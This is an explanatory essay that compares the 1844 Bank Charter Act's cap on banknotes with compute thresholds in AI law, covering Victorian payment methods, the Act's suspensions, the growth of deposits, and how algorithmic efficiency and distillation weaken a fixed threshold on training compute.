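# Limiting one measurable input: the Bank Charter Act of 1844 and compute thresholds for AI

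## Two rules that count one input

The Bank Charter Act of 1844, a British statute, limited the quantity of banknotes that banks in England and Wales could issue. It did not limit bank deposits, although people could pay one another by cheque from those deposits much as they paid with notes. Compute thresholds, which date from the 2020s, are provisions in AI laws that attach duties to a model, such as testing it or reporting on it, once its training has used more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, and a fixed threshold does not adjust for this.

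In both cases, lawmakers used one input that officials could count to address something large and hard to measure: the country's means of payment in 1844, and the capability of models to do serious harm in AI.

### How people paid in the 1840s

Suppose a shopkeeper owes a wholesaler £10 for cloth. In the 1840s he had four ordinary ways to pay.

The simplest way to pay £10 was with ten gold sovereigns. The economist W. S. Jevons explained in *Money and the Mechanism of Exchange* that an Act of 1816 obliged a creditor to accept silver only up to forty shillings (£2) in any one payment, so a creditor could refuse silver for the other £8.

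The shopkeeper could instead hand over two £5 banknotes. A banknote was a bank's printed promise to pay its bearer coin on demand, so the wholesaler didn't need to know anything about the shopkeeper as long as he trusted the bank. He could then pass the notes on to anyone else who trusted it. In *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), the economist John Stuart Mill observed that such notes served all the purposes of coin and made an equal amount of coin unnecessary. The banker who issued them had to keep enough coin in hand to pay any notes that holders brought back.

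The third way was a cheque. A deposit is a sum that a bank owes a customer, and a cheque is the customer's written order to pay some of it to another person. If the shopkeeper and the wholesaler used the same bank, the banker took £10 off one account and added it to the other, without using coins or notes. If they used different banks in the City of London, the two bankers settled at the Clearing House, where each afternoon the City banks exchanged the cheques they held on one another and paid only the differences. According to figures for 1839 that Mill takes from another economist, Thomas Tooke, the banks settled more than £3 million of cheques and bills a day with little more than £200,000 in notes, or about £15 for each pound of notes.

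Mill reports that merchants and larger dealers in London made all their business payments by cheque, which left notes and coin mainly for wages and small retail purchases. Cheques were harder to collect outside London. According to *The Clearing-House System*, until 1858 the Clearing House handled only cheques and bills drawn on its member bankers, and a country banker who received a cheque drawn on a distant country bank usually posted it to that bank.

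The last way, the bill of exchange, has almost disappeared from ordinary life. The wholesaler writes an order for the shopkeeper to pay £10 in two months, either to the wholesaler or to anyone he names. The shopkeeper signs the front, which binds him to pay on that date. The wholesaler can keep the bill until it falls due, or sell it to a banker for slightly less than £10. He can also sign the back and use it to pay his own supplier, who can do the same. Gorton (2020), in *Private Money Production without Banks*, studied 482 surviving bills, most of them from the industrial north of England. He explains that strangers to the original sale would accept a bill because everybody who signed it became liable for it. If the shopkeeper failed to pay, the holder could demand the £10 from any earlier signatory.

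Some bills passed through many hands. Mill repeats an example from the banker Henry Thornton, in which a farmer pays his grocer with a £10 bill on a London corn dealer. The grocer passes it to a sugar-baker, the sugar-baker to a West India merchant, and the merchant to a country banker, who sends it on again. Thornton counted five payments, just as if they had been made with a £10 note. Lewis Loyd, a banker in London and Manchester, told the House of Lords in 1826 that he had seen £10 bills with a hundred names or more, with slips of paper attached for names that didn't fit on the back.

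Gorton reprints estimates by the economic historian Rondo Cameron of how much of each form of payment existed in the United Kingdom in 1844.

| Form of payment | Amount in 1844 (£ million) | Share of total | Did the 1844 Act limit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 36 | 16% | No |
| Banknotes | 28.5 | 13% | Yes |
| Deposits | 80.5 | 37% | No |
| Bills of exchange | 75 | 34% | No |

The figure for bills is the least certain. Many bills stayed in a banker's drawer until they fell due and were never used to pay for anything else, and no record separates those from the ones that circulated. Even without bills, banknotes made up only about a fifth of the total. The size of the rest mattered because a person who buys on credit, in Mill's words, "creates just as much demand for the goods" as one who pays cash, and raises prices just as much.

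### Training compute and capability

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its core is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, and training is the process of adjusting them. To train on the sentence "The shopkeeper paid by cheque", a computer feeds the first four words into the network, which assigns a probability to every word that might follow. The training procedure then shifts all the numbers slightly in the direction that would have raised the probability of "cheque". Repeating this over a huge body of text teaches the network grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, because all of them help with prediction. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) writes that the many specialised techniques in modern AI mostly draw on the intelligence that comes out of this one simple process.

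This first stage is pretraining. It takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers track its progress by pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. They then refine the model for use in a second stage, post-training, largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that models learn in post-training to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants, among other things. He also points out that pretraining loss does not depend on post-training.

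All of this is arithmetic, which can be counted. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single calculation on two numbers with decimal points, such as 3.2 × 0.41. Training compute is the total number of such operations used to train a model. It is easily confused with a chip's speed, which engineers state in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100, a chip then common in AI work, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. To reach 10^26 FLOP, a figure that appears in several rules, a developer would need about 530,000 chip-weeks, or 50,000 of these chips running at full speed for nearly eleven weeks. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting newer chips for a run of that size would cost about $70 million, on what they call an optimistic assumption about prices and excluding staff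 and earlier experiments. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

Regulators like this number because a developer can calculate it before training begins, from the design of the network and the amount of data, and the company that rents out the chips can check it without seeing the model. Nobody can measure capability, meaning what a model can do, before the model exists or without access to it, and capability has no natural unit. Researchers score models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, but most benchmarks become too easy within a few years or even months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) addresses this with a statistical method that places models and benchmarks on one scale, so that researchers can compare models that never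 took the same test.

Training compute is therefore a stand-in for risk, and Heim and Koessler acknowledge that it is a loose one. More compute tends to mean lower loss, lower loss tends to mean greater capability, and greater capability tends to mean greater risk. Each link is imperfect, and the errors accumulate. The first two links have still held well enough for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such trends, to report in *AI scaling* that training with more compute, power and data has consistently improved performance.

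A developer can reach a given capability by using more compute or, as Barnett (2025) sets out, a more efficient algorithm. Using more compute means training a larger network on more text with the same method. A better method, such as a network design that picks out the relevant words in a passage more reliably, gets more learning from each operation. Algorithmic efficiency is the capability that a given amount of training compute yields. If it triples every year, a model that needs 9 × 10^25 FLOP today will need 10^25 in two years. Threefold a year is the standard estimate for 2012 to 2023, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) suggests a far higher rate since.

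Capability has other sources too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting a finished model compute for longer on each question. It also describes distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation can't advance the frontier by itself, however, because it requires a stronger model to copy.

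### The counted part and its substitutes

An airline that wants to limit the weight its aircraft carry might use a rule with the same structure. Its staff weigh checked suitcases, because those pass over a scale anyway, but not cabin bags. The total is the loaded weight of the aircraft, and suitcases are the part that staff count. A substitute is something uncounted that adds to the same total and can serve the same purpose as the counted part. A cabin bag is a substitute for a suitcase because it also adds weight to the aircraft and can also carry a pair of shoes. Deposits and bills were substitutes for banknotes, and better algorithms are a substitute for training compute.

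A limit on a measured input can be a ceiling, which forbids going above a number, or a trigger, which permits going above it but attaches a duty to doing so. An airline sets a ceiling if it refuses any suitcase above 32 kilograms, and a trigger if it charges extra for suitcases over 23. The 1844 limit on notes was a ceiling. Compute thresholds in present law are mostly triggers, and Heim and Koessler argue that they should serve only as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, and that most decisions about safeguards should depend on the results. They compare this use of thresholds to the European Union's rule that online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users must assess the risks they create. That rule does not cap the number of users. Some proposals for AI would set ceilings, and Barnett mentions thresholds above which a government might ban training altogether.

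The difference between a ceiling and a trigger affects how hard people try to get round the number. A banker who had reached a ceiling on notes could not lawfully issue more, so any further business had to take some other form. A developer who faces a trigger can accept the duty, and has a reason to stay below the number only to the extent that the duty is expensive or unwelcome.

Substitutes can grow for reasons unrelated to the rule, which is independent growth. Cabin bags became heavier when passengers began bringing laptops to work on during the flight, and this would have happened even if no one had ever weighed a suitcase. Avoidance is turning to the substitute because of the rule, as when a passenger at the check-in desk moves her shoes into her cabin bag to get her suitcase under 23 kilograms. The aircraft weighs the same in either case, but the remedy differs, because staff can watch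 for people moving shoes, while stricter enforcement at the suitcase scale does nothing about laptops. Dates and places can help distinguish the two afterwards. If a substitute was already growing before the rule began, or grew just as fast where no such rule applied, avoidance probably explains little of its growth.

Heim and Koessler class improvements in AI algorithms as independent growth, not circumvention. They reason that a developer who keeps the same algorithms and cuts compute to stay under a threshold also ends up with a weaker model. The argument is sound if the method stays fixed. Distillation weakens it, because a developer with access to a stronger model's answers can give up some compute and lose much less capability than the argument assumes.

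The two cases also differ in how their quantities combine. Notes, deposits and bills are all measured in pounds, so Cameron could add them up. Compute and algorithms combine by multiplication, because a better algorithm gets more from every operation, including those a regulator has already counted. A new deposit in 1844 did not change the value of existing banknotes, whereas a new training method changes what 10^26 FLOP can produce.

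Any quantity simple enough for officials to count will leave something out, so the existence of a substitute does not by itself show that a rule has failed. A ceiling on notes fails when notes stay at the limit but growth in deposits and bills raises the combined total. A compute threshold fails when developers train models capable of serious harm with less compute than the threshold, and so never become subject to the duties it triggers. Under what conditions does a rule that counts one input still work?

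## How the note limit of 1844 worked and why it was suspended

The Bank Charter Act limited the notes that banks could issue without holding more gold or silver, not the total number of notes in the country. Above that limit, the Bank of England's issue rose and fell with its stock of metal. The Bank kept within this rule for almost all of the next seventy years. In 1847, 1857 and 1866, however, the government authorised it to exceed the limit because a panic had brought it close to running out of notes to lend.

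### What the Act required

In 1844 the Bank of England was a private company with shareholders, as Lewis points out in *Christmas special* (2016). It issued notes, took deposits and made loans like any other bank. The *Bank Charter Act 1844* separated the notes from the rest of the business from 31 August of that year. A new Issue Department took over the notes and did little except exchange notes for metal and metal for notes. The Banking Department kept the deposits and the lending. Much of its lending was done by discounting bills of exchange, that is, buying them before they fell due. The Banking Department could not create notes, so to add to its stock of them it had to take gold to the Issue Department, as any member of the public could.

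The Issue Department could back £14 million of notes with securities, about £11 million of which was an existing loan from the Bank to the government. These £14 million of notes are called the fiduciary issue, from the Latin word for trust, because their backing depends on a borrower's credit rather than on metal. For every further note, the Bank had to hold an equal value of gold or silver in the vault, with the silver limited to a quarter of the gold. Anyone was entitled to exchange gold for notes at £3 17s. 9d. an ounce, or notes for gold coin. The public therefore decided how many notes were issued above £14 million by bringing gold in or taking it out.

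Many other banks in England and Wales also issued notes. Mises Wiki's *Bank Charter Act 1844* counts 277 of them, with £8.6 million in circulation against the Bank of England's £21 million. The Act let these banks continue issuing notes but capped each one's circulation at its average over the twelve weeks before 27 April 1844. Officials checked each bank's average over every four weeks against its limit, and a bank that went over forfeited the excess. A bank with a limit of £10,000 that averaged £11,000 would lose £1,000. The Act also barred anyone in the United Kingdom from issuing notes unless they were already doing so on 6 May 1844, when the Prime Minister, Sir Robert Peel, announced the plan. This ban covered any bill or other engagement payable to the bearer on demand, so a banker could not escape it by printing the same promise under another name.

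A bank that stopped issuing notes could never resume. When a bank stopped, the Privy Council could let the Bank of England increase its fiduciary issue, the notes backed by securities, by up to two-thirds of the lapsed amount. If a bank with a limit of £300,000 closed, the Bank could add £200,000 of these notes, and the government took the profit on them. An article in *Household Words*, the magazine edited by Charles Dickens, compared a banker who gave up his notes to a man who dies childless and leaves the Bank most of his paper estate. Dickens Journals Online reproduces the article.

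### Peel's case for limiting notes alone

The limit was based on the currency principle, which held that the amount of notes should vary exactly as the amount of gold coin would have done if there had been no notes. Its advocates, the Currency School, included the banker Samuel Jones Loyd (later Lord Overstone), Robert Torrens and G. W. Norman. Frame (2019), in *Between the ‘Bank screw’ and ‘affording assistance’*, traces the idea to David Hume's account of trade between countries that use only gold. On this reasoning, when Britain has a bad harvest, it imports more grain and gold leaves the country to pay for it. With less money at home, people spend less and prices fall. Foreigners then buy more British goods because they are cheaper, and the gold returns.

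New notes can interrupt this sequence. If £2 million of gold leaves and banks issue £2 million of new notes, people have as much to spend as before, so prices stay up and gold keeps leaving. Eventually the Bank has too little gold to honour convertibility, a noteholder's right to exchange notes for gold coin at a fixed rate. Britain had lost convertibility once before, in 1797, during the war with France, and Peel had helped to restore it by an Act of 1819.

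The opposing writers, the Banking School, included Thomas Tooke and John Fullarton. They argued that convertibility was enough control, since people with more notes than they wanted would return them for gold. They also regarded notes as one of several forms of credit, so they saw little reason to restrict notes alone.

Peel answered both points in the House of Commons on 6 May 1844, in a speech printed in Hansard, the parliamentary record. He thought surplus notes would come back too late, because new notes raised prices and higher prices produced a demand for still more notes. A country banker who saw gold leaving and reduced his own issue would only lose business to a competitor, so none did. Peel cited a banker named Hobhouse, who had told a parliamentary committee that country circulation often increased at the start of a gold drain.

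On 20 May, again according to Hansard, he supported the claim with figures from three earlier drains.

| Drain | Metal at the Bank of England (£ million) | Country banknotes (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1823 to 1825 | 13.8, falling to 3.0 | about 4, rising to about 8 |
| 1834 to 1837 | 9.9, falling to 4.1 | 10.1, rising to 11.0 |
| 1838 to 1839 | 9.7, falling to 4.3 | 11.7, rising to 12.7 |

The figures are good evidence that convertibility alone did not make the quantity of country notes rise and fall with the quantity of gold. They are weaker evidence that country notes had driven the gold out. Peel accepted that the Bank of England shared the blame.

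He gave less time to deposits, and told the House on 6 May that he would not weary it by discussing their precise nature. His main argument was that a note passes from hand to hand without endorsement and settles a payment at once, whereas a cheque or a bill is a form of credit. He also thought that notes affected the foreign exchanges in a way that other credit did not. In 1804 it took £118 10s. in Bank of Ireland notes to buy £100 in Bank of England notes. The Bank of Ireland cut its issue from £3 million to £2.41 million over two years, the English circulation grew, and the two currencies returned to par, although nobody had interfered with bills or deposits. This shows that changing the quantity of notes could move the exchange, but nobody had separately tested whether a large increase in deposits would also affect prices and the exchange.

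Peel's other reasons were practical. He wanted competition in ordinary banking because it made loans cheaper, and he saw no harm in cheap loans once the number of notes was under control. He had also considered making banks publish their assets and liabilities, but decided against it because, he said, a bank on the verge of insolvency could fill in any form of account he had seen and still hide its condition. Officials could count notes with much more confidence than they could judge a bank's accounts.

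Peel foresaw one way banks might avoid the note limit. The plan gave joint-stock banks in London, which were large partnerships with transferable shares, new freedom to accept bills of exchange. Some people feared that these banks would circulate small bills in place of notes. Peel warned that he would go back to Parliament at once if they tried, but he gave no similar warning about deposits.

### How a gold drain reached the banking reserve

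A simple example shows where the Act was vulnerable. Suppose the Issue Department holds £9 million of metal. It may then issue £23 million of notes: £14 million against securities and £9 million against the metal. If the public holds £20 million of these notes, the Banking Department holds the other £3 million. These notes, plus a little coin that can be ignored here, form its banking reserve, from which it must pay depositors and make new loans.

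Merchants now need £2 million in gold to pay for foreign grain. Drawing on deposits is easier than gathering that sum from the notes in circulation, which people are using for wages and shopping. A merchant withdraws notes from the Banking Department and exchanges them for gold at the Issue Department, which cancels the notes.

| £ million | Before the drain | After the drain |
|---|---|---|
| Metal in the Issue Department | 9 | 7 |
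| Securities in the Issue Department | 14 | 14 |
| Total notes issued | 23 | 21 |
| Notes held by the public | 20 | 20 |
| Banking reserve | 3 | 1 |

The total issue has fallen by £2 million, as the currency principle required, but the public has as many notes to spend as before because the whole reduction came out of the reserve, which has fallen by two-thirds. Frame notes that Overstone's side had complained of something similar in the 1830s, when a gold drain reduced the Bank's deposits and left much of its note circulation untouched. The Act concentrated this effect in one department with a small and visible stock of notes, rather than preventing it.

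If anxious depositors then withdraw another £1 million in notes to keep at home, the reserve is empty. The Banking Department must turn away the next depositor, even though the Issue Department still holds £7 million of metal. The Act set that metal aside for noteholders, and the Banking Department could not obtain it without notes.

To avoid this outcome, the Banking Department had to lend less. It raised its discount rate so that fewer people would sell it bills, and if that was not enough, it could stop lending altogether. Contemporaries called this turning the "Bank screw". Torrens expected other bankers to notice and reduce their own loans in proportion. J. G. Hubbard, a director of the Bank, later told a parliamentary committee that bankers should keep cash themselves and no longer count on the Bank to turn their securities into cash at any moment.

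Critics saw the danger before the bill passed. Peel replied on 20 May that anyone with idle capital could lend in a crisis, and that it was "better to prevent the paroxysm than to excite it". Hansard records that on 6 June a member asked what would happen if gold exports left the Bank unable to pay its liabilities in gold. Peel declined to answer "merely speculative" questions. He had some grounds for confidence, because the Bank held £16 million of metal, enough for £30 million of notes, and he thought commerce could use no more than £22 million. That left a reserve of about £8 million.

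### The suspensions of 1847, 1857 and 1866

The Act had no emergency clause, so ministers improvised when emergencies came. Peel had told the Commons that the power to enlarge the fiduciary issue was intended for replacing lapsed country notes, not for unforeseen contingencies.

The first crisis began with the failed harvests of 1846 in England and Ireland. Wheat prices rose, imports increased and gold left the country, while many investors still owed instalments on railway shares. According to Liberty Street Economics, merchants had bought grain in advance, hoping prices would rise further. Prices fell when a good harvest looked likely in 1847, and more than fifty corn merchants failed in August and September. The Bank raised its rate from 3 per cent in January to 5 per cent in August. Over the year its reserve fell from more than £8 million to £1.5 million.

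London merchants petitioned Parliament in August, complaining that they could not get good bills discounted on ordinary terms. The government refused to act, and Charles Wood, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, spent most of the year saying that a larger note issue would be against the law and would make matters worse. He gave way on 25 October, when the Treasury wrote to the Bank recommending that it lend more on approved security. If this took the Bank over the limit, the government would ask Parliament for an indemnity, a law protecting the Bank from liability. The Treasury set a minimum interest rate of 8 per cent and asked the directors to withdraw any extra notes as soon as possible. The Bank immediately lent more freely, and the panic subsided without the Bank having to issue any notes beyond the limit.

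Ten years later, a crisis began in the United States, where a railway boom in the Midwest collapsed and 62 of New York's 63 commercial banks closed, as Neumann recounts in *The Nightmare before Christmas* (2016). The crisis spread to British firms, and on 12 November 1857 Lord Palmerston's government suspended the Act, a decision Shakinovsky examines in *The 1857 Financial Crisis and the Suspension of the 1844 Bank Act*. This was the only one of the three suspensions in which the Bank used its permission to exceed the limit. It created £2 million of extra notes for the Banking Department, and less than half of that amount reached the public.

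The panic of 1866 followed the failure of Overend Gurney, the best-known discount house in London. Discount houses bought bills of exchange with money that banks lent them and could recall on demand. According to Lewis's *Unto us a lender of last resort is born*, investors rushed to withdraw their money from banks and other firms, and the Bank's Governors asked the Chancellor for an indemnity. He granted it the day after the failure, but the Bank stayed within the limit, as it had in 1847.

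| Date of the government's letter | Banking reserve | Interest rate | Did the Bank exceed the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 October 1847 | £1.5 million | At least 8% | No |
| 12 November 1857 | About £0.6 million | 10% | Yes, by £2 million |
| 11 May 1866 | £5.7 million that morning, and under £3 million expected by evening | 10% | No |

By 1914 the letter had become an accepted procedure. The *Currency and Bank Notes Act 1914*, passed in the first days of the war, freed banks from liability for any notes they had issued over the legal limit since 1 August if the Treasury or a letter from the Chancellor had authorised the issue.

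### Why depositors wanted notes

A deposit is worth its full value only if the bank that owes it can pay. Peel had told the Commons that of the 24 private banks that went bankrupt in 1840, 17 had paid their creditors nothing by 1844. A depositor who heard a bad rumour about his bank therefore had good reason to withdraw his money immediately, and his suppliers had reason to refuse his cheques. A Bank of England note did not carry this risk, since it was a claim on the metal and securities in the Issue Department.

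The demand for notes then moved from one institution to the next. Anson, Bholat and colleagues (2017) explain in *The Bank of England as lender of last resort* that when banks recalled their loans to the discount houses, the houses had to sell their bills at very low prices or default, unless the Bank of England bought the bills. Using the Bank's daily ledgers, they find that an average of 26 customers came to the office where it discounted bills on an ordinary day in 1847. On the worst days of a crisis, the number could be more than four times normal.

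Cameron estimated that deposits totalled £80.5 million in 1844. If depositors had asked for an eighth of that in notes, the banks would have needed about £10 million. They could have met some of this from their own tills, but the total is larger than the Bank's whole reserve at the start of 1847. Deposits reduced the need for notes only while people trusted their banks, and increased it when that trust failed. Tooke disagreed with Overstone's followers about how far deposits depended on notes in normal conditions, but they clearly did in a panic.

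A panic at home and a drain of gold abroad called for opposite responses. Raising the interest rate and lending less helped to bring back gold that had left to pay for grain. But when depositors were hoarding notes, refusing loans confirmed their fears and led more of them to withdraw their money. In 1847 the Bank faced both problems within a few months, and the Act provided only for the drain of gold.

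### Whether the limit caused the panics

J. Horsley Palmer, a former Governor of the Bank, told Parliament in 1848 that he thought the restriction had caused all of the previous year's pressure. Huang and Thomas argue more narrowly, in *The ghost of crises past, present and future*, that the Act unintentionally made it difficult for the Bank to act as a lender of last resort, an institution that lends in a crisis when others will not. Members of Parliament had made a similar point in the debate after the first suspension. The Spectator reported the complaint that the Act's framers had not sufficiently considered how the reserve would work.

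The best evidence for this view is how the panics of 1847 and 1866 ended. Both eased once the government gave the Bank permission to exceed the limit, and the Bank issued no extra notes. This suggests that many people had wanted notes only because they feared that none would be left. The Act gave them reason to fear this by capping the supply and requiring the Bank to publish its accounts every week, so any banker could watch the reserve shrink and see the advantage of applying early. The evidence is not conclusive, because the letter of 1847 also led the Bank to lend more from its remaining reserve, and those loans may have calmed people as much as the permission did.

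The limit probably made the last and worst weeks of each panic more severe, but it cannot explain how the panics began. The bad harvests, the speculation in grain and railway shares, and the American crash all had other causes, and Britain had gone through crises in 1825, 1837 and 1839 without such a rule.

Supporters of the Act believed that this pressure did good. Overstone wrote that it exterminated "noxious weeds", meaning firms that could survive only on constant borrowing. A banker who knew that the Bank might refuse him would keep a larger reserve and make fewer doubtful loans. The Bank would also have to respond sooner when gold began to leave. Under Palmer's looser guideline in the 1830s, it was supposed to hold its securities steady and let its notes and deposits fall as gold left, but in practice it bought more bills whenever merchants were in difficulty.

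Arithmetic supports part of this case. Since only £14 million of notes could be backed by securities, the metal in the Issue Department could never be less than the notes in the public's hands minus £14 million. With £20 million in circulation, the department had to hold at least £6 million of metal. Before the Act, the Bank's metal had fallen to £3 million in 1825 and £4.3 million in 1839. The rule forced the Bank to stop or seek permission while it still had a substantial stock of gold.

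The discipline was less precise than Overstone hoped. Anson and colleagues find that in 1847 the Bank kept its official rate below market rates while rejecting a growing share of the bills brought to it, so it was rationing loans when it could have charged more for them. In 1857 and 1866, its rate was usually above the market's.

The pressure also reached firms that had been sound. As each business sold goods to raise cash, prices fell and other firms' assets lost value, so a firm that could have paid its debts in August might be unable to do so in October. Frame reports that bankruptcies rose from 1,533 in 1846 to over 2,000 in 1848, and that unemployment in Manchester reached an estimated 18 per cent in the first half of 1848. Joseph Pease, who owned coal mines in County Durham, told a parliamentary committee that he had never seen so many of his workers pawn their Sunday clothes for food.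 The determination to uphold the Act in 1847 also led to cuts in spending on famine relief in Ireland. The limit was only one of several causes of this distress, but it harmed many people who had never speculated.

### The Act judged by its aims

Peel's first aim was to keep notes convertible, and they remained so until 1914. The Act deserves some, but not all, of the credit, because it guaranteed a minimum stock of metal. The Bank had already kept its notes convertible from 1821 to 1844 without a fixed limit, though with some narrow escapes, and discoveries in California and Australia soon greatly increased the world's supply of gold.

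The Act was also meant to make the quantity of notes follow the quantity of gold. The total issue followed gold by law, except for the excess of 1857, but the notes in people's hands did not have to follow it because the banking reserve could absorb the change, as the worked example shows. This was a serious defect by the Currency School's own reasoning, since only money that people spend can affect prices.

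Peel also hoped the Act would prevent a repetition of the crises of 1825, 1836 and 1839, but three major panics occurred in its first twenty-two years. About half a century of financial stability followed 1866, but Lewis attributes it to what the Bank had learned about its role in a crisis. Those lessons concerned lending freely, which the limit made harder. Anson and colleagues observe that each crisis did less damage to national output than the one before, and think the Bank's emergency lending was arguably part of the reason.

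Peel also hoped the Act would check reckless speculation, but it did little to do so. The railway and grain speculation that ended in 1847 took place while the limit was in force, and much of the credit behind it came from bills and deposits, which the Act did not limit. The Act was more successful in bringing the issue of notes under the Bank of England. The country banks gave up their rights to issue notes over the following decades as they closed or merged, and the last private issuer in England and Wales stopped in 1921.

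### A strict rule applied with discretion

Frame uses a distinction from legal theory between rules and standards to explain why a law meant to remove discretion ended up depending on it. A rule states in advance what must happen if a certain event occurs. For example, if a holder presents a note, the Bank of England must pay a fixed weight of gold. A standard sets an aim and leaves officials to decide what it requires in each case, as with the Bank's present duty to maintain price stability. Rules let people plan and prevent officials from favouring their friends, while standards let officials respond to events that nobody foresaw.

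Rules and standards become more alike in practice, according to Frame. Officials working under a standard develop habits that resemble rules, as the Bank did with Palmer's guideline. Officials applying a rule must still decide what to do when following it would produce a result they find intolerable, and they cannot find the answer in its wording. Wood faced that choice in October 1847. He told Parliament afterwards that the Act was a product of human wisdom, and that strict execution was not indispensable "under all circumstances".

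The Act was supposed to make bankers careful by convincing them that no help would come, but the exception brought help in 1847 and had done so three times by 1866. A banker who expected another letter had less reason to keep a large reserve. Enforcing the limit without exception would have preserved the incentive to be careful, but only if ministers were prepared to let a panic continue, however many sound firms it ruined. Frame doubts that such a commitment is believable, since the minister who must keep it also sees the damage.

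The governments of the time kept the Act in force but departed from it openly and briefly. The high interest rate discouraged borrowing by anyone who could manage without the Bank, and the need for an indemnity brought the decision before Parliament. In quieter periods the Bank could still point to the limit when it refused a loan. Frame contrasts this with the financial crisis of 2008, when American and European authorities stretched or worked around the laws that restricted rescues and left lawyers arguing about whether they had broken them. The Victorian method was more candid and is one possible model for exceptions in AI law, but it depended on conditions particular to banking. Ministers could see the reserve falling and knew which remedy was needed, and a single letter could supply it within a day.

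## How bank deposits grew outside the limit

In 1844 people and firms in the United Kingdom held between £2 and £6 in bank deposits for every £1 of banknotes, depending on the estimate. By 1891 they held about £19. The quantity of notes hardly changed, so almost all of the change came from growth in deposits. The Bank Charter Act encouraged that growth, but deposits were already rising fast before 1844, and most of the later increase would probably have happened without the Act.

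### How a bank without notes creates money

A country bank could make a loan by giving the borrower its own notes. The new joint-stock banks in London had no notes of their own to lend. *The English Banking System* (Withers and Palgrave, 1910) explains that a London banker instead added the loan to the customer's account and let him draw cheques on it.

Suppose a bank lends a cloth merchant £1,000 by crediting his account. The merchant now owes the bank £1,000, and the bank owes him a £1,000 deposit, which he can spend whenever he likes. Nobody else's balance has fallen, so total deposits in the country have risen by £1,000.

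The merchant pays a mill owner £1,000 by cheque. The mill owner takes the cheque to his bank, which adds £1,000 to his account and has to collect the money from the merchant's bank. On the same day, customers of the mill owner's bank write cheques for £950 to customers of the merchant's bank. Clerks from the two banks compare totals at the Clearing House, and the merchant's bank pays the £50 difference.

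| £ | Before the loan | After the loan | After the banks settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant's bank: cash | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,950 |
| Merchant's bank: loans | 8,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Merchant's bank: deposits | 10,000 | 11,000 | 10,950 |
| Mill owner's bank: cash | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,050 |
| Mill owner's bank: loans | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Mill owner's bank: deposits | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,050 |
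| Both banks: deposits | 20,000 | 21,000 | 21,000 |

Together the banks owe their customers £1,000 more than before, but they still hold £4,000 of cash. The extra deposit lasts until the merchant repays his loan, when his bank cancels both the debt and the deposit.

A bank that lent much more freely than its neighbours would soon run short of cash, because its customers would write more cheques to other banks' customers than they received. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises concluded in *The Theory of Money and Credit* that each bank can expand its lending only slightly before it must wait for the others to do the same. When all of them expand at the same pace, their customers' cheques largely cancel out. The only other restraint was the ratio of cash to deposits that bankers thought prudent, since the law did not set one.

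### Credit from bills of exchange

Bills of exchange increased deposits, because a bank could buy a bill by crediting the seller's account. The seller could then spend the deposit while the bank held the bill. In *United Kingdom*, a guide to the country's historical financial statistics, Thomas therefore warns against adding all bills to all bank credit, because this would count such sums twice.

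Merchants could also create credit through bills with very little money behind them. In *The History, Principles And Practice Of Banking*, Gilbart reprints a parliamentary committee's account of firms that failed in 1857 after granting "open credits". A London firm would allow a merchant abroad to draw bills on it up to an agreed sum. The firm's promise to pay made the bills easy to sell, so the merchant got his money at once. He undertook to send funds to London before the bills fell due, but often sent only more bills. The London firm put up no money and earned a commission of 0.5 to 1.5 per cent.

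One such firm owed about £900,000 when it stopped payment, and its capital at the last stocktaking had been less than £10,000. The committee thought these credits pushed the prices of goods too high and kept them there. Peel had feared that surplus notes would have the same effect, but this credit required no increase in the note issue.

According to Thomas, merchants began to use fewer bills for trade within Britain from about the middle of the century, although bills continued to finance foreign trade until 1914. Some of the later growth in deposits therefore replaced bills, which the Act had also left unlimited, so people who switched from bills to cheques were not avoiding the limit on notes.

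### Notes and deposits from 1844 to 1913

Victorian banks had no general duty to publish their balance sheets, and private banks rarely did, so every total for deposits includes some guesswork. Easton's *Banks And Banking* collects the estimates that bankers and statisticians made at the time. The table below compares several of these, and Cameron's estimate for 1844, with the total supply of notes in the United Kingdom. The note figures come from Hirst and Palgrave's *Statistics for Great Britain*, a set of tables prepared for the National Monetary Commission, an American inquiry into banking.

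| Year | Notes (£ million) | Deposits (£ million) | Deposits per £1 of notes | Source and coverage of the deposit figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 39 | 80.5 | 2 | Cameron, United Kingdom |
| 1850 | 38 | 260 | 7 | Newmarch, all UK banks |
| 1871 | 41 | 662 | 16 | Palgrave, coverage not stated |
| 1876 | 42 | 644 | 15 | Dun, without the Bank of England and discount houses |
| 1891 | 41 | 761 | 19 | Dick, without savings banks and foreign and colonial banks |

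Four of the years have no figure for notes, so the figure comes from the nearest year that has one: 1856 for 1850, 1868 for 1871, 1883 for 1876 and 1892 for 1891. The 1844 figure is about £10 million higher than Cameron's own estimate of notes, which is close to the total for England and Wales alone.

The apparent fall in deposits between 1871 and 1876 probably comes from a difference in coverage. Dun's full total for 1876 was £783 million, including £71 million at the Bank of England and £68 million at the discount houses. The lower figure, which excludes both, is the better measure of what the public held, because other banks kept money at the Bank and lent to the discount houses.

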